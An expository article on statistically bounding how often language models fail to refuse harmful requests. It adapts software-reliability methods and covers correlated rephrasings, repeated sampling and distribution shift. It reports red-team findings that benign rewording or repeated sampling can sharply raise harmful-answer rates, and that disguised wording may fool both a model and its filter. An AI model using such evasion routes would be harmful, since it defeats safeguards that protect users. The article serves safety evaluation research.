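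Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data in an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. Over six stages of debugging, the failure probability per input of a program called A1 fell from 0.98 to 0.00077. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the six values implies that each fix divides the failure probability by about 4.1. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours. To keep the probability of failure over that time below 10⁻⁹, its failure probability per input must be below 10⁻⁹/360,000, or 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, A1 would reach that level after 23 bugs were fixed. But bug 23 would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug that must be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

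The growth model saves so little time because the last bug that needs fixing causes failures only slightly more often than the developer's target rate, so waiting for it to appear takes almost as long as waiting for a failure at the target rate. For A1, the model shortens the 1.14 million years by a factor of 3.4. The straight line is also optimistic, since the last three measured fixes reduced A1's failure probability by an average factor of only 1.5 each.

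Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in the test records of a command-and-control system. They used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure after various numbers of failures and fixes.

| Failures so far | Total testing time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to next failure (seconds) | Testing time divided by mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
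| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 71 |

Between the first row and the last, the testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Testing tends to find frequent faults first, so the ones that remain take longer to find, and fixing them helps less. In a 1984 study of nine IBM products, Edward Adams estimated that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. In Zhao's example, removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. Likewise, a developer who reports having fixed thousands of failing prompts has given little information about the remaining failure rate.

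A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) considers this the most serious objection to growth models for safety-critical software. The cautious response is to treat the program as new after every fix and count only the clean tests since then. There is more reason for this caution with language models, because a programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines, while further training adjusts the numbers inside the model that shape its answers to all prompts. Training that improves the model's answers to the failing prompts can therefore cause new failures on other prompts.

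Researchers are still adapting these methods to AI. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, want to carry over reliability growth, among other techniques. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper limit, without extrapolating, on the chance that the next run will contain a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it is low enough. On records of real sessions with coding agents, it was tighter than limits from the Good–Turing estimator, a standard method for estimating the chance that the next animal observed will belong to a new species.

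This method helps a developer who has found some failures and can deal with them. It can't improve on the rule of three when a test finds no failures, because every possible failure is then of an unseen kind. It also assumes that the chance of a new kind of failure never rises during testing, which would be false if a fix created one.

### Combining several versions

Hardware engineers get very high reliability from ordinary parts by installing duplicates. Software engineers have tried something similar by having separate teams write three programs to the same specification and taking a majority vote of the outputs. The system then fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together with a probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input per second, the system's failure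 probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is ultra-reliable. Testing each version on a few million inputs would be enough to check the one-in-a-million figures.

The calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the hourly failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Testing the combined system would not establish whether the failures are independent. In one of their examples, each version fails once per 100,000 hours, so independent versions should fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If they failed together once in 10 million hours, more than 300 times as often, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of producing no joint failure.

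John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that such experiments can only refute independence for programs that fail fairly often. For ultra-reliable programs, joint failures are too rare to observe, so "negative results are possible, but never positive results."

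Littlewood and Strigini give one reason for the joint failures, which is that some inputs are harder than others for every team. Let *q*(*x*) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input *x*, and *p* its average over all inputs. Two versions from separate teams both fail with probability

E[*q*(*x*)²] = *p*² + Var[*q*(*x*)]

Two versions that each fail with probability *p* can fail together more often than *p*², the rate that independence predicts. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version separately has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Then *p* is one in 1,000, and independence predicts one joint failure in a million inputs. The true rate is one in 10,000, because both versions fail on 1% of the hard inputs.

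A developer who adds a separate safety filter to a model faces the same difficulty. If the model and the filter each miss one harmful request in 1,000, the developer can't simply multiply the two rates and claim that only one in a million gets past both, because wording that disguises the purpose of a request may well fool both.

### Evidence other than tests

If testing can't supply enough evidence of reliability, some might come from how the developer made the software. Aviation regulators largely take this approach. Their guidelines for airliner software, DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, set out good practice but don't assign a failure rate to the resulting software, because the committee that wrote them didn't trust any method of calculating one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if *n* projects have used a development method and all reached the required reliability, a uniform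 prior gives the next project an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of reaching it too. After ten successes that is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of falling short by an unknown amount. They add that developers rarely had such records.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) takes a more favorable view of the aviation guidelines. In nearly 30 years, no accident that destroyed an airliner in passenger service has been attributed to DO-178B software failing to meet its requirements. This is good evidence that the practices work, but much of it comes from years of passenger flights. At 3,000 hours a year each, the world's roughly 27,000 commercial jets in 2021 would log some 80 million hours annually, far more than any test before release. Littlewood and Strigini had written that only a great deal of use could reveal such reliability. The record also excludes accidents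 in which the software met requirements that were unsafe, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

A mathematical proof that a program matches its specification can rule out whole classes of fault. But the proof may contain a mistake, and a flawed proof gives no information about the failure rate. The specification may also leave out something that matters in the real world. For refusals, the specification is the main obstacle, since nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer.

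An analyst can combine these kinds of evidence by using the developer's record to set the prior and then updating it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini expect this to support somewhat stronger claims, but not dramatically stronger ones. Littlewood gives the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose main protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of code. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts had evidence from the development process, extensive testing and automated code analysis. They agreed that it did not support that requirement but did support a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands. Engineers then re-examined the safety of the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 was enough.

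### Where the limit lies

None of this means that very low failure rates are always out of reach. Butler and Finelli themselves exempt slow systems that a tester can run fast. They put the expected test time at

*R* × *K* × *t* / *P*

where *K* is the number of inputs per hour in use, *t* the length of the mission in hours, *P* the allowed chance of failure during the mission and *R* the time it takes to test one input. With a tenth of a second per test and the same ten-hour requirement, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years. One that receives an input every hour needs 32 years, and one that receives an input every month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli didn't think this would help with flight control, where the computer has to respond many times a second. They also warned that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

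Other software is easier to test. After regulators had licensed Sizewell B, engineers ran the roughly 46,000 failure-free demands needed for 99% confidence that its main protection system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated setup that ran and checked 320 tests per second on each processor core, using a control algorithm then in use. At that speed, a 32-core computer could take less than eight minutes to complete the 4.61 million failure-free tests needed for 99% confidence that the algorithm fails at most once in a million tests.

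For small programs, Ashmore proposes testing every possible input. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷ possible inputs, about 134 million, which the same computer could test in under four hours. Testing them all would remove the need for statistics, provided that the checks were correct and the program kept no memory of earlier inputs. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test this way.

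Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had wanted to show how much evidence each claim needs, so that readers could judge whether collecting it was practical. Readers of the 1993 papers have often credited them with a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but they replied that they had proposed no such number and that it would be absurd to apply the same limit to all systems. By 2011, faster computers had already made much longer simulated tests possible, though this moved some of the doubt to the test equipment and the scoring.

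### How far the comparison holds for language models

A model that has to refuse harmful requests is more like a reactor's protection system than a flight computer. It acts when a request arrives, so its reliability is more naturally measured per request than per hour. Daniels and Tudor report that the guidance for the highest safety level in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, is 300,000 failure-free demands for a protection system, but three billion failure-free hours for a system that runs continuously.

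Prompts are also quick to run, and a tester can send many at once. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in ten million takes about 30 million prompts without a failure. At 100 prompts a second, that is three and a half days. A bound of one in a billion would take almost a year at the same speed, or three and a half days at 10,000 prompts a second. These tests are large, but they take far less time than the centuries Butler and Finelli calculated in 1993, so running time alone doesn't rule out showing such low failure rates for single prompts. The tester would still need enough different prompts and a judge that almost never makes mistakes.

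But speed and low cost increase use as well as testing. In Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance of avoiding failure depends only on the ratio of past testing to future use. If a service receives 100,000 harmful requests a day, a test of 30 million prompts with no failures gives a 50% chance of no failures in the next 300 days. Even at a failure rate of one in ten million, the service would produce a harmful answer about every 100 days.

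The computing needed for testing also costs money. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible on a limited budget when the aim is to estimate precisely the failure rate of a model that succeeds 99.999% of the time. A precise estimate takes far more data than an upper bound. To estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within 10%, a tester would need about 384 failures, which would take about 38 million prompts. The cost rises when each test is a long conversation or a session in which the model works as an agent.

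Daniels and Tudor raise a more basic objection to using these statistics for software. The formulas assume that the chance of failure stays the same from one run to the next, but a program can carry information between runs. They describe one program that counts its runs and fails when the counter overflows, after 65,535 correct results. Another fails on 29 February after running correctly for 35,040 hours, almost four years. If they are right, a long run without failures is even weaker evidence about conventional software than the 1993 papers suggested. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh fits the assumption better, since earlier prompts can't affect later ones, but one that remembers past conversations fits it less well. Zhao notes that changes to system prompts, filters or request routing can also make earlier results out of date.

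Unlike most language models, conventional software can be perfect. A program with no faults gives the right output for every input, so *q*(*x*) is 0 everywhere. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that good practice and proofs are evidence for a "probability of perfection" rather than for a particular failure rate. Littlewood had earlier shown how to use such a probability. For example, suppose a complex protection system fails once in 10,000 demands and has a simple backup with a 99% chance of being perfect. If the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup is perfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻²). Engineers can make that claim without testing anywhere near a million demands.

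This argument doesn't carry over to a model that samples its answers. Every possible next piece of text has a probability above zero, unless the developer makes the model always choose the most probable piece or excludes improbable ones. Without such a restriction, every whole answer, including harmful ones, has some chance of appearing. *q*(*x*) is then above zero for every prompt, and the strict worst-case claim is false regardless of the test results.

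The chance may still be too small to matter. If a harmful answer required ten pieces in a row that each had a probability of one in 1,000, it would appear once in 10³⁰ attempts. Only measurement can show whether the failures that matter are this rare, and in some models they aren't. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled 100 answers to each prompt at each temperature and found that 5.5% were failures at temperature zero and 7.6% at 1.0. These are averages, and some prompts may fail far less often than others. In Larsen's experiment, most prompts got the same label all twenty times, but twenty refusals in a row are compatible with a per-prompt failure probability of up to 14%.

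Aircraft engineers also know much more about what they are testing than AI developers do. The forum essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how they specify what a system must do and the conditions it must withstand, then build models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts. A test checks a prediction that the engineers already have good reason to believe, which is the kind of strong prior that Littlewood and Strigini's calculation requires. Nobody has a comparable theory that uses the numbers inside a language model to predict which wordings of a harmful request it will refuse. Refusal tests therefore have to supply much more of the evidence for reliability than flight tests do.

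## Do a thousand rephrasings count as a thousand tests?

A tester can run 30 million prompts in a few days, but first has to find 30 million different ones, and the easiest way is to reword a smaller set. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 phrasings of one harmful request at random and the model refuses them all. These are 1,000 tests of that request, and they show with 95% confidence that the failure rate over its phrasings is below 0.3%. But they may amount to only one test of harmful requests in general. If the model treats a request the same way however someone words it, the other 999 phrasings add no information, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after one trial without a failure is 95%.

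### Intents, phrasings and answers

A test built from rephrasings samples at three levels. The tester chooses intents and then phrasings of each intent, and the model generates one or more answers to each phrasing. Answers to different phrasings of one intent tend to be alike because the phrasings ask for the same thing. If safety training covered that kind of harm poorly, the model may mishandle many of them. Answers to the same phrasing are even more alike because the model computes them from identical text.

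*Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how much rewording affects benchmark scores, splits the variance of the results into the same three parts. For a refusal test with *I* intents, *m* phrasings of each intent and *k* answers to each phrasing, the variance of the measured failure rate is

( *A* + *B*/*m* + *C*/(*mk*) ) / *I*

Here *A* is the variance between intents in their average failure rates, *B* is the variance between phrasings of the same intent, and *C* comes from the random sampling of answers. Extra phrasings shrink the *B* and *C* terms, and extra intents shrink all three. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that a test which holds temperature and the scoring rule fixed can't average out their effects, so the tester should report how changing them affects the result.

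### The design effect

Pollsters have a similar problem when they interview several people in each village. Neighbors often share opinions, so 100 interviews in one village carry less information about a country than 100 interviews in different villages.

Let *r* be the correlation between the results for two phrasings of the same intent. It is 0 if one result gives no information about the other, and 1 if they always match. The sum of *m* results has a variance of *m* times σ², the variance of a single result, plus *r*σ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of their average:

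σ²/*m* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

The part in square brackets is the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would carry about as much information. Skipping this step is a mistake that biologists call pseudoreplication.

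Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. Kaur calculates that with *r* = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for groups of ten and 3.4 for groups of 25. If AdvBench's 520 prompts consisted of 52 families of ten with that correlation, the effective sample size would be 274.

Adding phrasings can't raise the effective sample size above *I*/*r*. With 50 intents and *r* = 0.1, the limit is 500. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and the tester writes 100 phrasings of each of the 50 intents. The measured rate then has a standard deviation of 0.46 percentage points. Ten times as many phrasings would reduce that only to 0.45. Spreading the original 5,000 prompts over 500 intents would reduce it to 0.19.

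Testers rarely publish the data readers need to calculate *r*. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found that none reported these data. Measurements exist for other tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated runs of the same programming problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the same answer ten times, and the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Both studies repeated identical text, so results for different phrasings of a harmful request should be less correlated.

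If a test has some failures, the tester can calculate a margin of error without estimating *r* separately. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought clustered standard errors to AI evaluation from the social sciences. With this method, a group counts as a single observation if its results always match, as separate observations if they are unrelated, and as something in between otherwise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases, which has a similar effect. Such methods need many groups, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50. For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model of the groups. Like the usual margin of error, a clustered standard error is zero when a test has no failures.

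### Fifty intents with a hundred phrasings each

Suppose a tester writes 50 intents, draws 100 phrasings of each, samples one answer to each phrasing and finds no failures in the 5,000 answers. The right upper bound on the failure rate depends on what the tester wants to claim.

If the tester wants to claim only that the failure rate is low on average over these 50 intents, and drew the phrasings of each intent independently, all 5,000 phrasings count as separate tests. The 95% upper bound on the average failure rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/5000), or 0.06%. This bound holds even if the model handles some intents much worse than others, because the formula assumes that all the intents have the same failure rate, and for a given average, that is when zero failures are most likely.

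This calculation doesn't use the correlation *r*, even if phrasings of the same intent usually pass or fail together. The correlation matters only when the 50 intents are meant to represent others that the tester might have chosen. *GYROval* cites Abadie and colleagues, who found that the need for an adjustment depends on how the researcher drew the sample, not only on whether results within a group are alike.

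A claim about new intents is much harder to support. If the model fails on either every phrasing of an intent or none of them, one phrasing is as informative as 100, so the test amounts to 50 trials and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. This bound holds for any correlation between phrasings, provided that the tester drew the intents independently from the population the claim covers. The model can't pass all 100 phrasings of an intent more often than it passes a single one, so counting the 100 as one trial never makes the bound too low.

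The tester may instead want a bound for each intent. If the model refuses all 100 phrasings of an intent, that bound is 2.95% at 95% confidence. But with 50 intents, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 92%. To make all 50 hold together with 95% confidence, the usual correction allows each only a 0.1% chance of error, which raises each bound to 6.7%.

That correction suits a tester who will publish a bound for every clean intent even if other intents fail. When all 50 are clean, the bound on the average gives a tighter bound on each one. Fifty failure rates that average at most 0.06% add up to at most 3.0%, so none can be above 3.0%. The tester has to choose between the two methods before seeing the results.

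### Correlations between the extremes

For most models, *r* is probably somewhere between 0 and 1. A beta-binomial model covers this range. It gives each intent its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, and treats the phrasings of that intent as independent trials at that rate. The average failure rate is *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the correlation is *r* = 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). The chance that *m* phrasings of one intent all pass is

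*b*/(*a* + *b*) × (*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) × … × (*b* + *m* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *m* − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next phrasing passes if all the earlier ones did. The factors get closer to 1 because every pass makes it more likely that the model handles this intent well. Raising the product to the 50th power gives the chance of a clean test, and the upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%.

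A common shortcut is to put the effective sample size into the formula for independent prompts. With 50 intents and 100 phrasings of each, the two methods can give very different bounds on the failure rate over new intents.

| Correlation *r* | Effective sample size | Bound from the shortcut | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.060% | 0.060% |
| 0.01 | 2,513 | 0.12% | 0.086% |
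| 0.1 | 459 | 0.65% | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 99 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 55 | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Kaur advises against the shortcut because the exact formula requires a whole number of independent trials, which an effective sample size isn't. The shortcut also relies on the design effect, which measures how much the number of failures varies, whereas the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. The choice of method can change a decision. For AdvBench with imaginary families of ten, the shortcut gives a bound of 1.09% after a test with no failures and the beta-binomial model gives 0.82%, so only the beta-binomial model rules out a failure rate of 1%.

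The beta-binomial bound still depends on the assumption that failure rates across intents follow a beta distribution. Suppose instead that a model fails on about 10.6% of the phrasings of 5.8% of intents and never fails on the rest. The correlation is again 0.1, and the model would pass the 50-by-100 test 5% of the time. Its average failure rate is 0.61%, more than twice the beta-binomial bound for that correlation.

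A clean test also can't be used to estimate *r*, because its results don't vary. The tester has to take *r* from somewhere else, such as an earlier model that failed more often, and assume it carries over. Without this assumption, the bound is 5.8%. Using more intents is safer. A clean test of 1,000 intents with five phrasings each also takes 5,000 prompts, but its bound is 0.3% whatever the correlation.

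### How much does wording matter?

Testing rephrasings is useful because a model's response can depend on a request's wording as well as its intent. Angell and colleagues found that wording matters a great deal, at least for small open models. They had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, and estimated the failure probability of each version with a method designed for rare outputs. The rewrites weren't meant to defeat the safeguards, but they could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude.

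For one request, the original wording had a failure probability of about one in a million with Phi-4, one in eight million with Llama-3.1-8B and one in 5,000 with Qwen2.5-7B. With the worst rewrite for each model, the probabilities were 19%, 28% and 45%, respectively. A tester who sampled 10,000 answers to the original wording from Llama-3.1-8B would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. The tester would have at least a 28% chance with one answer to each of the 26 wordings.

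Angell and colleagues checked their estimates on 100 requests by sampling 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimated risk.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

These are the worst of 25 rewrites, so a typical rewrite would raise the share by less. Some of the published rewrites leave out part of the original request, so a change in meaning could account for some of the shifts. Grok-3 wrote the 25 rewrites of each request as a single list, so they weren't independent draws. A tester who produced 100 phrasings this way couldn't assume the independence that the 0.06% bound requires.

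Shifts of this size are evidence that *r* is below 1, but they don't show how far below. The correlation depends on absolute differences in failure probability. A rewrite that raises the probability from one in a billion to one in a million makes almost no difference to *r*, because both wordings would pass any ordinary test. A rewrite that raises it from near zero to 28% lowers *r* much more.

Models also give contradictory responses to harmless requests. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built the ParaGuard set from 2,000 harmless prompts, many of which sound risky, and five paraphrases of each. They compared every prompt a model refused with the five most similar prompts it accepted. They scored how differently the model processed the refused and accepted prompts, using its word representations and the probabilities it gave to the text.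 They classed a refusal as "confused" if its average score was at least 0.75.

About half of the refusals by two Llama 2 models from 2023 were confused, compared with 41% for Mistral 7B and 0.4% for Qwen 3 8B. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, so their overall refusal rates would not have revealed this difference.

The confusion rate is not an estimate of *r*. The five accepted prompts could be paraphrases of other requests, and a program identified refusals by looking for words such as "sorry". The results may not carry over to harmful requests either. Anonto and colleagues suggest that refusals of riskier wording are more consistent, because Mistral 7B's confusion rate was 28% for risky-looking paraphrases and 59% for a group of safe, close ones. But the paraphrases in that safe group shared more words with the original prompts. The rate was 27% for safe paraphrases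 that shared few words with the originals, so word overlap explains the gap better than risk does.

### Many answers to the same prompt

Repeating a prompt can reveal failures that a single answer would miss. In Angell and colleagues' experiment with 10,000 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 16.6% to 99.5% for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

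A request counts toward these shares if even one of 10,000 answers is harmful, so the shares aren't failure rates, and they can only grow as the tester samples more answers. The ranking of models can also change with the number of answers sampled. Llama-3.1-8B had fewer requests with a harmful answer than Qwen2.5-7B after a few answers per request, but more after 1,000.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) adapts an idea from electronics, where engineers use heat or vibration to expose faults sooner. The method sends the same prompts to a model many times, at several sampling temperatures. The main experiment tested four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. In a short test with three answers per prompt at temperature zero, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. With 100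 answers per prompt at the same temperature, GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma failed 19.5% of the time.

Broadwater concludes that short tests can hide large differences between models, but sampling more answers makes an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. The short test gave no points for a harmful or incoherent answer and half a point for one that neither helped much nor clearly refused. Under the same scoring, GPT-OSS-20B would have scored about 0.92 on the longer test and Gemma about 0.88. Chance should rarely move a score based on 270 answers by more than about 0.03, so something else probably differed between the two tests, perhaps how the judge applied the scoring rule. The broad definition of failure also covered more than harmful answers, which made up 1.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers and 5.4% of Gemma's.

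Broadwater also found that the estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 answers per prompt. By then, most of the remaining variance comes from the choice of prompts, and little comes from the sampling of answers. If all 9,000 answers from one model had contained no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for new prompts, however correlated the answers, would still have been 3.3%, the same as for 90 answers to 90 prompts.

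The 2023 model card for Claude 2 is an early example of confusing these levels. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, but the card reported the number of prompts that produced a bad answer, which was four. Kaur calculates a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts.

The card also gives some evidence that answers to the same prompt were correlated. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled answers were bad, which would be two or three out of five, so the four prompts produced at least five bad answers in total. If five bad answers had been distributed at random among the 1,640, there would have been only about a 2% chance of two or more being for the same prompt. Treating all 1,640 answers as independent would therefore have made the result look more precise than it was. If Anthropic had published the number of bad answers for each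 prompt, readers could have estimated the correlation.

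## Does the result hold for real users, and is the scoring right?

A confidence bound applies only to the prompt distribution that the tester sampled from, but users' prompts come from a different one. The bound also reflects only the failures that the judge detected. Collecting more independent prompts doesn't fix either problem.

### From test prompts to users' prompts

Let *Q* be the prompt distribution in the test and *P* the distribution in use. Kaur imagines a model that fails on every prompt in some set and on no others. If those prompts are very rare in *Q* but make up nearly all of *P*, the model will probably pass the test and then fail on nearly every prompt in use. Without some assumption about how *P* and *Q* are related, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

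Engineers have met real cases of this. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, advise people who want to use a program's past record as evidence of its reliability. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The developer's records leave that mode out because it isn't normal operation. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the program will fail, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the records. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the distribution of inputs in the records must be identical to the customer's, not just similar.

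That requirement is stricter than it has to be. Suppose that no prompt is more than *c* times as likely in use as in the test, so that *P*(*x*) ≤ *c* × *Q*(*x*) for every prompt *x*. Then

failure rate in use = sum of *P*(*x*) × *q*(*x*) ≤ sum of *c* × *Q*(*x*) × *q*(*x*) = *c* × failure rate in the test

A test of 5,000 independent prompts with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate under *Q*. With *c* = 100, the bound under *P* is 6%, and lowering it to 0.06% would take 500,000 prompts with no failures. In the maintenance mode case, *c* is infinite because a prompt with zero probability under *Q* has a nonzero probability under *P*.

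If the limit *c* holds for all but a share *e* of users' prompts, the bound becomes *c* times the test bound plus *e*. With *c* = 100 and *e* = 3%, the bound is 9%, and more testing on the same *Q* cannot bring it below 3%.

Small differences in word choice can make *c* very large. Suppose a request has ten words, with five interchangeable options for each. The test picks all options equally often, while users choose the most popular one 60% of the time at each position. Each of those popular words is then three times as likely in use as in the test, so the phrasing that combines all ten is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely. Multiplying 0.06% by 59,049 gives far more than 100%, so the bound is useless.

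A tester can do better by controlling *Q*. If the tester draws a share *w* of the test prompts at random from real use, then *Q*(*x*) is at least *w* × *P*(*x*) and *c* can't exceed 1/*w*, whatever the other prompts are. But with 1% of 5,000 prompts from real use, *c* is at most 100 and the bound is 6%. The 50 real prompts alone would have given a bound of 5.8%, so the other 4,950 didn't strengthen the claim about users, though they may have been useful for finding failures.

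It also helps to know how the test differs from real use. Suppose 20% of harmful requests are in languages that make up only 1% of a test, and that within each language the test prompts are representative. Then *c* is 20, and a test of 3,000 prompts with no failures gives a bound of 2%. If the tester instead writes 600 of the 3,000 prompts in those languages, *c* falls to 1 and the bound falls to 0.1% with the same number of prompts.

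### How far benchmarks are from real traffic

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. One similarity measure compared the words in two prompts, giving more weight to rare words. The other compared their meanings, which a small language model represented as lists of numbers. The benchmark prompts had average similarities of 0.18 and 0.19 to each other on these measures, but only 0.057 and 0.055 to the real queries.

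This is good evidence that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, as expected, because most people ask chatbots for help with things like code and homework. But a refusal test should be compared with the harmful requests that people actually send, and LMSYS-Chat-1M can't stand in for those, as Kaur says explicitly. A benchmark could be far from ordinary use and close to real misuse, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Average similarity also can't provide *c*, because *c* depends on the single most underrepresented prompt.

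Companies that run chatbots can draw test requests from their own records. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, on "challenging requests drawn from production" as well as on prompts from people trying to break it. The production requests are closer to real misuse than a benchmark is, but they were deliberately chosen to be hard, like those in OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. Such a sample may leave out requests that earlier models handled well, and a new model might fail on some of them.

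Even a random sample of harmful requests is hard to draw. If one message in 1,000 is a request that the model should refuse, finding 3,000 of them means searching about three million messages, which requires an automatic filter. A filter that misses 5% of harmful requests leaves them out of the test, so the upper bound on the failure rate for all harmful requests can't go below 5%. The missed requests may well be the oddly worded ones that the model is also most likely to misread.

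*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) shows how badly a limit on the error rate can fail when the questions change. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence in each answer. If the confidence was above a threshold, the system gave the answer; otherwise it passed the question to a person. Shen set the thresholds with 200 questions and issued a certificate only if an upper confidence bound on the error rate, corrected for the number of thresholds tried, was below 20%.

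Two Qwen models received certificates on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. On new ARC questions, their error rates were 8.1% and 10.8%, well within the limit. Shen then applied thresholds chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The same two models had error rates of 21.3% and 30.8%, both over the limit, so their ARC certificates did not hold for this other kind of question. Three other models, which had not received certificates on ARC, also exceeded the limit, by 12.6 to 30.6 percentage points.

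### Reusing the test prompts

The standard calculation also assumes that the developer finished the model before seeing the test prompts. If the developer trained on those prompts, the model may have learned to refuse their particular wordings. This is a greater risk with public test sets, since anyone can include them in training data. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep sets of prompts private and control access to them.

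Choosing among several versions of a model is a milder form of the same problem. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 prompts without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and releasing it would look justified.

The correction that makes 50 separate bounds hold at the same time also works here, if the developer fixes the number of versions in advance. Each of the 20 versions can be allowed only a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, which requires 597 clean prompts instead of 299. The number of prompts grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions, so trying many versions requires surprisingly few extra prompts.

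*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* puts this into practice for safety filters that each consist of a language model and written instructions. The researchers split their data into three parts. They used the first to write 20 candidate sets of instructions and the second to calculate a corrected upper bound on the share of attacks each candidate missed. Among the candidates whose bound was below the target, they chose the one that let through the largest number of harmless messages. They used the third part for a final check. The targets were loose, at 10%, 20% or 30% of attacks missed, with a 10% total chance of error. Whenever the method certified a candidate, the share of attacks missed in the final check was within the target.

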